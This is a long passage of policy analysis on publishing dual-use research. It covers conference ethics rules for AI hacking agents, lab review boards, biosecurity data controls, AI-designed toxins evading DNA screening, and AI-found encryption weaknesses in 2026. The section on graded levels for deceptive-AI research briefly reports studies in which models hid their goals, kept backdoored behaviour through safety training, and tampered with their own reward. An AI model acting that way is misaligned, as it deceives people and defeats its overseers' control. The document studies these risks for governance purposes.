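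USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), issued in July for the 2027 conference, makes the ethics appendix optional, though strongly encouraged. Reviewers must still judge the ethics of each paper, and they or the chairs can reject it on ethical grounds. A second appendix, on open science, remains compulsory. There, authors must say where reviewers can find their code and data or explain why they cannot share them. If the paper is accepted, they must publish whatever they can. "Adversarial risk" is an acceptable reason for withholding material. Researchers who build a hacking agent must therefore justify withholding its code, but need not justify releasing it unless a reviewer asks.

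NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, takes a lighter approach. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, describes its ethics review board and a checklist that prompts authors to think about possible harm to society. The 2025 checklist also included a question about safeguards for any data or models with a high risk of misuse, but answering "no" was not in itself a reason for rejection.

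Preprint servers have the least power to prevent harm. On arXiv, where most AI researchers post their work, moderators check within days that a submission is scholarly and in the right category, but they do not assess how someone might misuse it. If an author withdraws a paper, earlier versions stay online. The biology server bioRxiv does screen submissions for biosecurity risks, so a quick check of this kind is practical.

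USENIX lets researchers post a preprint while their paper is under review. Papers for the first round of the 2027 conference were due on 25 August 2026, with decisions set for 3 December, so a paper could have been public for three months before the chairs rejected it. Researchers whose papers are accepted may choose to request an embargo until the conference opens in August 2027, which would give a company time to fix a flaw.

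Peer review also seems to make little difference to how authors handle misuse. Preprints in the survey discussed ethics about one and a half times as often as peer-reviewed papers, but a larger share of the preprints released code or prompts (68% against 40%). The samples were too small to rule out chance, and most of the papers predate the 2026 conference rules. Happe and Cito doubt that those rules will help much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing a risk without reducing it.

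### GPT-2 and staged release

The debate over whether AI researchers should publish everything began in earnest with GPT-2. In February 2019, OpenAI released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and withheld the larger ones. It released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. OpenAI called this a staged release, intended to let it watch how people used each version and update the risk assessment before releasing the next.

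In November OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That result is hard to interpret because the delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been dangerous enough to justify it. The Brown students' copy appeared before the nine months were over, so the effective delay depended on how quickly others chose to work.

Companies soon moved from delaying the release of weights to not releasing them at all. The developer instead keeps the model on its own servers and controls what users can do with it, which researchers call structured access. OpenAI also withheld more of the science. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason counted. Anthropic said the same year that it rarely published research on making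 models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

A university group with a hacking agent cannot release a smaller version first, because the agent's ability comes largely from a model that someone else sells. Few groups could afford to run the agent as a service with checks on users. Managed access, in which the group gives the code only to verified users under conditions, is cheaper. Happe and Cito suggest that model providers could also screen the requests that agents send them, but this would not affect anyone who used a downloaded model.

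### Review boards inside laboratories

Wasil and colleagues proposed in 2023 that AI companies review their own papers and releases before publication. Each company would set up a board with at least one member from its technical safety, governance and security teams. The board would work as follows:

1. Researchers contact the board early, ideally before they start a project or a large training run.
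2. Before publication, they fill in a questionnaire. One question asks them to imagine that the release has led to a catastrophe, such as 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and to explain what happened. If they can tell a plausible story, they should consider other ways to release the work.
3. The board reads the abstract and skims the paper, and exempts it if the risk is clearly low.
4. Otherwise it reads the whole paper and recommends publishing, not publishing, or publishing without certain details.
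5. The company's leaders decide, unless the company has chosen to make the board's recommendations binding.

The delay would be modest. Wasil and colleagues suggest a limit of about two weeks, which is much shorter than the wait for a conference decision. They expected a board to review only three to ten major decisions in full, but they made that estimate when OpenAI listed 18 publications a year. A company whose AI agents now help write papers might submit many more.

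Expertise is also less of a problem than at a university, since the board's members work on AI risk every day. Independence is the weak point. Wasil and colleagues say that a member who advises against a release the leadership wants may fear retaliation. They also warn that a questionnaire can create a false sense of safety, because people who have already decided to publish can find reasons to justify doing so. If the board's advice were neither binding nor public, outsiders would have no way to check for either problem.

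The board might discourage some defensive work, since outside researchers find flaws in published methods that the company's staff miss. Partial publication would reduce this effect. But the proposal would not cover most of the papers in Happe and Cito's survey, because universities rarely have a governance or security team that reads manuscripts. A university could adapt the questionnaire more easily than it could adapt the board.

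### Graded levels for research on deceptive models

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) proposes rules for a related field, in which researchers build models that deceive people to study how deception works. The EU's AI Act bans certain deceptive systems from the market but exempts research on them. The paper's proposal borrows from biosafety levels, which set a laboratory's precautions according to what a germ can do, regardless of what the researcher intends.

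Researchers score a project from 1 to 4 on five dimensions: how many ethical principles its misuse would violate, how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, how many people it could affect, and how vulnerable those people are. The highest score sets the project's level, and each level includes the safeguards of the levels below it.

- **Level 1** requires ordinary ethics approval, informed consent where people take part, and a record of how the deception works.
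- **Level 2** adds an isolated code repository with access logs. Published papers must discuss dual use and describe the implementation only in general terms.
- **Level 3** requires researchers to develop and publish ways to detect and counter the deception alongside the deceptive system. They must also register the project with their institution, monitor the system and obtain an outside review before publication.
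- **Level 4** limits the full method to named, vetted people. Researchers must notify the government, pay for or otherwise arrange outside security audits, and remove critical details from the paper.

If a university applied the level 3 rule to hacking agents, researchers would have to produce a defence with every agent. This would address the gap that Happe and Cito found, since only four of the 54 papers they reviewed give defenders advice specific to AI attackers. The rule would demand much more than an ethics appendix, and it would add useful work rather than only restrict research. It could also delay papers considerably, because a good defence may take longer to build than the agent.

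Starace and colleagues used their system to rate eight published projects. They gave level 1 to a program that bluffs at Liar's Poker, and level 3 to a well-known experiment showing that standard safety training could not remove a hidden behaviour researchers had trained into a model. Two projects received level 4. In one, a model drafted amendments to real congressional bills while hiding which company would benefit. In the other, models that had learned minor ways of gaming their training later tampered with their own reward.

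These examples strengthen the objection about defensive work. The two level 4 projects examined how models deceive so that others could recognise the problem, yet the researchers would have had to cut important details and restrict access to the method, making it harder for other groups to check the results or build on them. Starace and colleagues answer that nobody can verify a researcher's intentions, and that a published method also reaches people with different intentions. That is a good reason to control working code, but a weaker reason to control a finding that mainly serves as a warning.

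Self-interest can also influence the scoring. Starace and colleagues gave one of their own projects, a game character that misleads players, a level 2. They write that its method "transfers directly to any persuasion context", although direct transferability is one of the things that should move a project to level 3. They justify the lower score by saying that someone would have to rebuild much of the system to use it elsewhere. An outside reviewer might have accepted this, but Starace and colleagues acknowledge that nobody independent has tested the scores and that institutions would adopt the scoring system voluntarily.

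### Compulsory submission and publication elsewhere

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes a much stronger form of prepublication review. It lists 28 ways to check compliance with a hypothetical treaty halting the development of AI far more capable than people. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for such a halt. Under one proposal, organisations and researchers likely to do banned work would register their plans with a verification authority, which could be a technical body staffed by member countries. Under another, they would submit their results before publication. Submission would be compulsory, whereas cryptographers once sent papers to the US National Security Agency voluntarily.

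Scher designed these measures to detect forbidden progress in AI, so they would apply to hacking papers only if a treaty specified it. The authority would ask whether a paper contains banned research, a narrower question than whether its benefits outweigh its risks. He suggests that automated classifiers could do much of the screening and keep delays short. But he accepts that the consequences of a research plan are hard to predict. Classifiers would not remove that difficulty, and they would be most likely to misjudge novel results.

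Scher warns that officials could use the power to stop a paper for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that sensitive information could leak. Security researchers would have particular reason to worry about suppression, because they often publish findings that embarrass companies and governments. Even the much milder conference rules have raised the concern that strict standards could discourage valuable security work, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity research is getting new ethics rules*. Some of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed feared instead that authors would comply by having a language model write the ethics section.

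No authority could review work that researchers do not submit. Scher cites an estimate that about half of the innovations behind two leading models required the computing power of fewer than eight high-end AI chips, an amount he considers effectively undetectable. Building a hacking agent can take even less computing power, since researchers can rent the model. Researchers in a country outside the treaty could also publish freely, and an author could ignore a company board or a conference and post a preprint.

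Wasil and colleagues also propose "responsive release" to make waiting more attractive to scientists, who often rush to publish because the first to do so gets the credit. A team would put its paper in an encrypted private archive with a timestamp and a short explanation of why it was holding back. The team would publish only when another team published something similar, or after a fixed period, and the timestamp would show who had the result first. Robert Hooke did much the same in the seventeenth century, when he announced his law of springs as an anagram.

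This would not stop the other team, and the two teams would probably still have to share citations and press coverage. Someone would also have to decide when two papers are similar enough. For hacking agents, whoever decides should consider the code, because if the first paper describes an agent without releasing it, a second paper that includes a working copy could still do harm.

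## AI protein design, DNA screening and restricted biological data

In 2021 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, gave a talk on how someone could misuse AI that designs drugs. The talk was at a conference organised by the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The company's model, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and normally gives them lower scores if they are likely to be toxic. For the talk, its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and his colleague Fabio Urbina made the model reward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules with a higher predicted toxicity than VX. Urbina, Ekins and two co-authors described the exercise in *Nature Machine Intelligence*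 in 2022.

Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the toxicity figures are only predictions. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Ekins and Urbina wondered whether running the program had already crossed an ethical line, and they decided not even to narrow the list down by computer. In the same article, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design* quotes a similar warning from the security scholar Margaret Kosal. Someone would still have to synthesise the substance and handle it safely, which is difficult with known agents and harder with new, unstudied ones.

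The exercise offered a would-be poisoner less than one might expect from 40,000 molecules, because the known agents were already in public databases and making the new ones would have required a skilled chemist. It was more useful as evidence about oversight. The company had worked on Ebola and neurotoxins, yet its scientists wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us". They began to consider it when a weapons-protection laboratory invited them to speak at a conference. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* notes that speakers at this conference often start to think about misuse of their own work once they receive the invitation. The company had NIH grants for its software, but federal review policies at the time covered pathogens and biological toxins, not synthetic chemicals such as VX.

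The published paper omits details of the method that its reviewers could see. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a later set of slides by Ekins, reports that the Spiez Laboratory approved the text before submission and that the editor and reviewers then removed more material than the authors already had. These cuts probably hindered amateurs more than experts, because MegaSyn resembles freely downloadable open-source software. Publication attracted official attention, including a White House briefing and a telephone call from the FBI. Ekins still asks whether the paper should have been published, and he now recommends weighing benefits and risks before such work starts.

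Urbina, Ekins and their co-authors also proposed that people seeking risky models, data or code could join a waiting list while someone checked their credentials. They said developers could offer a model only through an application programming interface (API), which lets users send requests without holding a copy, and could limit how many molecules each user generates. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought such rules were premature until someone had shown that the technology could readily help make a weapon.

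### Testing the DNA suppliers' screening

A biologist who designs a protein on a computer can order the DNA that encodes it from a commercial supplier, then use cells to produce the protein. Major suppliers use software to screen orders for pathogens and toxins. This screening is one of the few points where someone other than the designer examines a design before the protein is made.

Screening software needs a list of sequences to look for, but governments do not organise their databases of dangerous agents by sequence, as Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, therefore curates a shared sequence database. In 2025 it spun out the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium to work with outside experts on a list of sequences that screening systems should catch.

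AI design tools weaken this check because they can produce a version of a protein that has a different sequence but may still work the same way. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Bruce Wittmann, an applied scientist at the company, began to test how serious the problem was. They and their colleagues used AI tools to generate altered versions of proteins of concern, such as the poison ricin, and ran their DNA sequences through the screening software that suppliers use. Separately, they used computer predictions to estimate which versions were most likely to remain harmful, without making any of the proteins.

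The software often recognised the natural toxins but missed many of the altered ones. One program flagged only about 23% of the toxic variants, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, and in some cases detection of ricin variants fell to zero. After Microsoft reported the problem, most vendors updated their software. Average detection rose to 72% of the variants, and the updated programs caught nearly all of the designs the researchers rated most hazardous.

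The importance of the 28% that screening still missed depends on how many of those proteins would work. Altering a protein can stop it from working, and a supplier gains nothing by flagging a harmless one. If the hazard ratings are right, most of the remaining misses are harmless. But the ratings also came from software, so a few dangerous designs could have received low ratings. Laboratory tests could show how reliable the ratings are, but they would require making new toxins.

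Screening that detected every altered version of ricin could still miss dangerous proteins that are entirely new, because it looks for known proteins of concern. A comment published by the Science Media Centre said that predicting which new proteins could be dangerous would be a harder task for the future. An updated program also cannot screen orders sent to suppliers that don't use it.

### Warning suppliers before publication

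Horvitz and Wittmann borrowed the practice of coordinated disclosure from computer security, working on fixes for the software before making its weakness public. They first contacted trusted organisations such as the gene synthesis consortium and alerted biosecurity experts in federal agencies, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz writes that the company worked confidentially with partners on the tests and fixes for ten months, and delayed publication until the fixes were in wide use. The paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after the project began.

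Two years is a long delay by software standards, and anyone who found the weakness independently in that time could have exploited it. The delay still seems reasonable by Shevlane and Dafoe's test. An attacker would have needed skill in both protein design and laboratory work, so probably few people could have found the weakness and used it. Defenders had a remedy they could distribute as a software update, which made the weakness more like a software flaw than like the bird flu virus.

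No law required any of this, and Microsoft decided whom to tell and when to publish after consulting government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Horvitz reports that some of them wanted everything published so that others could reproduce and build on the results, while some wanted to withhold the details to reduce the risk.

### Who can see the restricted data

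Microsoft's compromise was to publish the paper but keep the sensitive data and code under managed access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, runs the system. It divides the material into several tiers according to the potential hazard, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. A request goes through the following steps:

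1. The researcher gives IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use.
2. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research.
3. An approved applicant signs a usage agreement for the material in question, including a promise not to disclose it.
4. IBBIS releases the material.

The arrangement also allows IBBIS to declassify material when the risk subsides, and to hand its duties to another trusted organisation if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme permanently. Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard.

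The 2012 Geneva meeting rejected redaction of the bird flu papers partly because no system existed for giving vetted researchers access to the restricted data. Microsoft had such a system in place before it published. Its task was easier, since it had two years to prepare and no outbreak surveillance depended on the data. IBBIS can refuse an applicant or hold a signatory to a contract, but it cannot retrieve a file that an approved user has passed on. Any committee would struggle to detect an applicant who has a real university post but lies about why they want the data.

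### Leaving viruses out of the training data

Screening and managed access deal with designs and tools that already exist. A developer can also try to prevent a model from gaining a dangerous ability by excluding the relevant data from its training. The law does little to restrict that data. The Federal Select Agent Program controls who in the United States may possess the most dangerous pathogens, but not who may access their genetic sequences (EBRC, 2026). Chemistry has a similar gap. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* mentions long-standing restrictions on making or possessing certain compounds, but anyone with a computer and basic coding skills can now use machine learning in chemistry.

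Evo 2, presented in February 2025, is the best-known example of excluding data from training. It is a language model for genomes, which learns patterns in DNA much as a chatbot learns patterns in text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. As a result, Evo 2 was poor at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect people, roughly how well they survive and multiply. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, was trained without viral proteins and showed a similar drop in performance on virus-related tests.

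This approach is weak because anyone who has the weights can continue the training. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* reports that some of its own authors trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans. The retrained model was better than the original at predicting human-virus sequences left out of the extra training, so the exclusion did not last once the weights were public. The test measured prediction, which is much easier than designing a working virus, so it does not show how much dangerous ability a person could restore.

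Excluding data on human viruses also hinders defensive research, because a model trained without it is of little use for designing vaccines against those viruses. Vaccine researchers may have to retrain the model themselves. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that no expert-backed guidance exists on which data poses a meaningful risk, so some developers make their best guess and leave out viral data voluntarily.

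### Biosecurity data levels

Pannu, the law professor Doni Bloomfield and seven colleagues propose controlling the data itself, before it reaches AI developers. In 2025 more than 100 researchers had endorsed data controls at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting, where geneticists discussed precautions for the new technique of recombining DNA. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* sorts data into five biosecurity data levels, according to what an AI model could learn from it:

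| Level | Data | Main access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on properties such as host range and evasion of diagnostic tests, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
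| BDL-3 | Data on transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the use |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants that are more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than natural strains, for virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would bring their code to the data in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system, instead of taking the data away. Staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way on OpenSAFELY. For AI, the environment would also have to stop users from exporting the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data, since the weights can contain much of the information in that data.

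The rules would apply only to new data, but they would cover all scientists, including those without government grants. Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The lead researcher would classify a project before collecting any data, and an institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline. The Board would handle the most worrying types of experiment itself, and researchers could appeal to an independent body. These rules would address two weaknesses of the bird flu case, because review would happen before a dangerous result exists and private laboratories would not be exempt.

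The definitions of levels 1 to 4 need more work. Bloomfield's group criticises the existing rules on dual-use research for asking scientists whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", a test it considers too vague for non-experts to apply, but its own definitions use the same phrase. The group accepts that its categories are preliminary and wants the Board to replace them with objective rules that name virus families, types of data and quantities. Until then, two committees could classify the same dataset differently.

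The table puts functional data, which links a virus's genes to what the virus does, at the higher levels because Bloomfield's group doubts that a model can work out properties such as transmissibility from sequences alone. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. Researchers have also used genomic language models to help generate new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* notes that this raised concerns about small viruses with pandemic potential. If models can learn enough from sequences, the most dangerous ability would come from level 1 data, which has the weakest controls, and the group acknowledges that its proposal would then need revision.

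Some of the technology is also unproven. Level 3 includes confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide data even from the system's administrators. According to the proposal, keeping sensitive data hidden this way throughout a research project is an unsolved problem and may be impossible. Another measure recognises users by how they type and move the cursor, but it needs months of records for each user, which a scientist who joined the system because of a new outbreak would not have.

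### Managed access to biological design tools

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, has concentrated on the models. In *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, Carter and Butchello (2026) set out four risk levels for tools that make predictions or designs from biological data. They recommend full public release only for level 1 tools, which could do very little to help someone cause harm. At higher levels, users would have to show that they are legitimate, with stricter requirements as the risk increases.

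The level of access matters as much as the tool. A developer that offers only an API can monitor use and maintain safeguards that someone with the weights could remove. Carter and Butchello would therefore hold API users to a lower standard than people who want the whole model. AI companies use a similar system for models that can find software flaws.

Some developers of biological tools already limit access to them. Anyone can use a version of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins, but only people with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights. EvolutionaryScale offers ESM3 through an API and openly provides a smaller version for academic research. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, is building managed access into its own AI platform and working with the research organisation RAND to identify how someone might misuse it.

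The rule for access to AlphaFold 3's weights shows that commercial and security aims can diverge. A university researcher can download the weights, but a pharmaceutical company with a professional security department cannot. This is a sensible way to protect a product, but an academic address is weak evidence that someone is harmless. A security rule would base access on what applicants intend to do with the weights and how well they can protect them.

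Developers also need to know which level their tool belongs to. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* recommends testing models before release and prioritizing tests for abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as a pandemic. Axios reports that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments. The US policy on pathogen research does not require these assessments, because it largely exempts purely computational work. For now, the NTI framework depends on developers and funders choosing to follow it.

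### Vaccines, poorer countries and data already online

Controls on pathogen data would do the most harm at the start of an epidemic. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post by a University of Virginia researcher who otherwise praises the data levels, applies them to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus openly on 10 January. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attaches to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine candidates before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work would probably have fallen under level 3 or 4. Under a literal reading of the table, even the genome would have been level 1 data, which requires managed access.

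Bloomfield's group expected this objection and would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak". But in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the outbreak would be, and a panel of experts would have had to decide without enough evidence. An automatic exception for any new human virus would avoid the delay. It would also release the kind of data the system is meant to protect, and the Board could not withdraw it if the outbreak turned out to be small. The automatic exception still seems the better choice, because in a pandemic a delayed vaccine is certain to do harm, while misuse is only possible.

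Access rules can also exclude scientists in poorer countries, who may need the data most urgently. Even light checks can be an obstacle. GISAID, a database of flu and other virus genomes, requires users to register with an institutional email address, which a doctor at a small clinic may not have. Carter and Butchello make fair access one of their two central principles and want criteria that any legitimate researcher can meet. They also recommend that funders offer developers free or cheap computing to host their models. Access through an API helps because a laboratory with an ordinary internet connection can use a model it could not afford to run.

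Fair access to trusted research environments is harder to provide because they need secure computing on the scale of AI training. Bloomfield's group proposes that Congress pay to build a platform for small laboratories, with user fees covering its running costs. An American platform might not help a laboratory in a country where an outbreak starts. That country might then have less reason to share its samples, a worry that also arose over the bird flu papers.

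The objection that the data is already public is strongest against restrictions on sequences. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist writing for NTI, thinks that removing existing data from the internet would probably be futile and could harm research and public health systems that depend on it. The proposal for data levels would leave existing data, including virus sequences, online, so its controls would not have prevented the retraining of Evo 2. Controlling new sequences of familiar viruses would create paperwork for many researchers and probably add little security.

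The case for restricting access is stronger for functional data. Yassif points out that most of the data needed for future biological models does not exist yet. Large experiments that measure what thousands of mutations do to a virus are expensive and require expertise, so relatively few laboratories run them, and those laboratories could put the results under managed access from the start. Restricting this data could also give developers less reason to withhold their models' weights, because they would know that the most dangerous data was hard to get.

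According to Yassif, it is still an open question whether controls on human pathogen data would be enough or would have to extend to other biological data. Restrictions also have to be much the same in every country, because a dataset that one country restricts is still available to everyone if another posts it online. Bloomfield's group concedes that its system can work in the long run only if all nations with significant biological laboratories adopt similar rules.

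## The weaknesses in encryption that AI companies reported in 2026

Microsoft could warn the DNA suppliers quietly because there were few of them and they could update their software. AI companies faced a harder version of this problem in late 2026, after they found weaknesses in encryption. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) announced that leading AI companies had privately reported "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". It did not name the companies or the systems. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and sets the encryption rules for the government's most sensitive networks. Two days before the announcement, the AI company Anthropic had published a separate result on encryption, and many people confused the two.

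Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy in one direction and very hard in the other. In RSA, which protects many websites and banks, the easy direction is multiplying two large prime numbers and the hard one is working out the primes from their product. Elliptic curve cryptography uses a different problem that allows shorter keys, and its 256-bit versions are common in browsers and messaging apps. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a powerful enough quantum computer could solve both problems. Nobody has built one, but in 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published replacement standards, known as post-quantum cryptography, to resist such machines. Two of them, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

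### Anthropic's published result

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had used its models to find better attacks on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard, and on a simplified version of the standard cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026).

Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption* reports that the company shared its next findings with several cryptographers on 16 November and gave drafts to the US government. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that an app developer wrote on 28 November that he had heard an AI laboratory had cracked 2048-bit RSA, and that Elon Musk replied that he had heard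 the same from a few people. The next day an Anthropic engineer linked to the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which made the rumour seem more credible. Germany's cybersecurity agency began to examine the claims, according to The Business Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers containing results from unreleased versions of its Claude models. One describes a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The algorithm is asymptotically faster than earlier methods, so it overtakes them once the keys are large enough. At the key sizes in use, it is far slower than existing attacks, which are themselves impractical. The review group, whose 21 members include researchers at MIT and Stanford, estimated that breaking today's standards this way would take at least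 10^301 quantum operations. The papers contain no faster attack on the main lattice systems for ordinary computers.

The result still matters for the choice of future standards. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use "structured" lattices, whose extra regularity makes them efficient. Anthropic said the attack lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while its other three papers increased its confidence in unstructured ones. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes the review group's advice to continue the move to post-quantum encryption, because much smaller quantum computers than the new attack needs would break today's systems. The group also expects the attack to improve. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the group asked NIST to standardise systems based on a wider range of mathematics,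 even if they are somewhat less efficient.

Anthropic handled the mathematics responsibly, letting outside experts check the work before publishing it in full. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), the MIT computer scientist Vinod Vaikuntanathan argued that the only way to make people trust encryption more was to have the best AI models try to break it. Anthropic communicated less successfully. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had received a draft, asked why "random folks like me" had been left to reassure people that cryptocurrencies were unaffected. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the episode "a clown show" because the laboratories had stayed silent.

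### The undisclosed discoveries

On 2 December, the NSA said that the companies' discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, presented "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The same day, it issued a joint statement with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. That statement said that the government had consulted the companies and currently assessed that recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the systems concerned.

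Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026). Both could be true if the new attacks are still expensive or incomplete. An attack that needs several more years of work would threaten military information that must stay secret for decades, but not a card payment made tomorrow.

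That evening Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle published a joint appeal urging organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards "as soon as possible". The appeal, printed in full in Tom's Guide's *NSA delivers bombshell warning over ‘significant threat’ to online safety*, does not describe any discovery. Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, wrote that his company had been briefed on something and that it was "a big deal".

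The strongest confirmation came on 3 December, when Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms currently in use. He said it was "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's published research. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not identify the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer.

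Anonymous sources supplied the other details. As of 4 December, neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed any of the following reports:

- **Who made the discoveries.** The *Financial Times* reported that unpublished results from OpenAI and Anthropic had prompted the warning. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* quotes a US official who also distinguished the discovery from Anthropic's published work, but would not name the companies.
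- **Which systems are affected.** HeadTopics' *NSA warns AI discoveries threaten encryption, urges shift to post-quantum cryptography* relays an NBC News report that the research had sharply shortened the time attackers would need to develop a break of P-256 and Curve25519, two widely used 256-bit elliptic curves. Two of the *Financial Times*' sources said 2048-bit RSA was not broken.
- **What the NSA asked for.** The *New York Times* reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the NSA. The request came weeks before the public warning and before the rumours about RSA, according to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*.

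Prince's public advice conflicts with the reports about RSA. According to Gongora's *Digital security*, when someone asked Prince what was affected, he answered, "Assume anything that uses RSA or elliptic curve cryptography". He may have been telling people what to replace rather than describing the discovery, since a quantum computer would threaten both methods.

### Why a broken cipher is hard to disclose

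Security researchers developed coordinated disclosure for flaws in software. It usually works as follows:

1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor that makes the software. If many vendors are affected, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can contact them.
2. The finder sets a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days.
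3. The vendor confirms the flaw, writes a patch and distributes it.
4. The finder publishes the details, often after allowing users some extra time to install the patch. If the vendor misses the deadline, the finder usually publishes anyway.

Without the deadline, many vendors would leave reported flaws unrepaired. Publication lets other researchers check the patch and look for similar mistakes. Both practices depend on somebody being able to repair the flaw within months.

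A public standard such as P-256 has no single vendor. Companies and volunteers around the world have built it into browsers, servers, phones and hardware. Someone who finds a weakness in it could warn the largest companies privately, as evidently happened with Cloudflare, but could not warn every user without making the weakness public. The owner of a factory control system might never hear about the problem.

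Replacing a cryptographic algorithm also takes years. In 2005 the Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang and two colleagues announced a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a function that digital signatures relied on. In 2017 researchers produced the first practical collision, two different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. NIST still allows some uses of SHA-1 until the end of 2030. The post-quantum transition is larger. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes a US executive order of June 2026 that sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the government's most important systems and 2035 for the rest. Some equipment keeps the same encryption for as long as it is in use.

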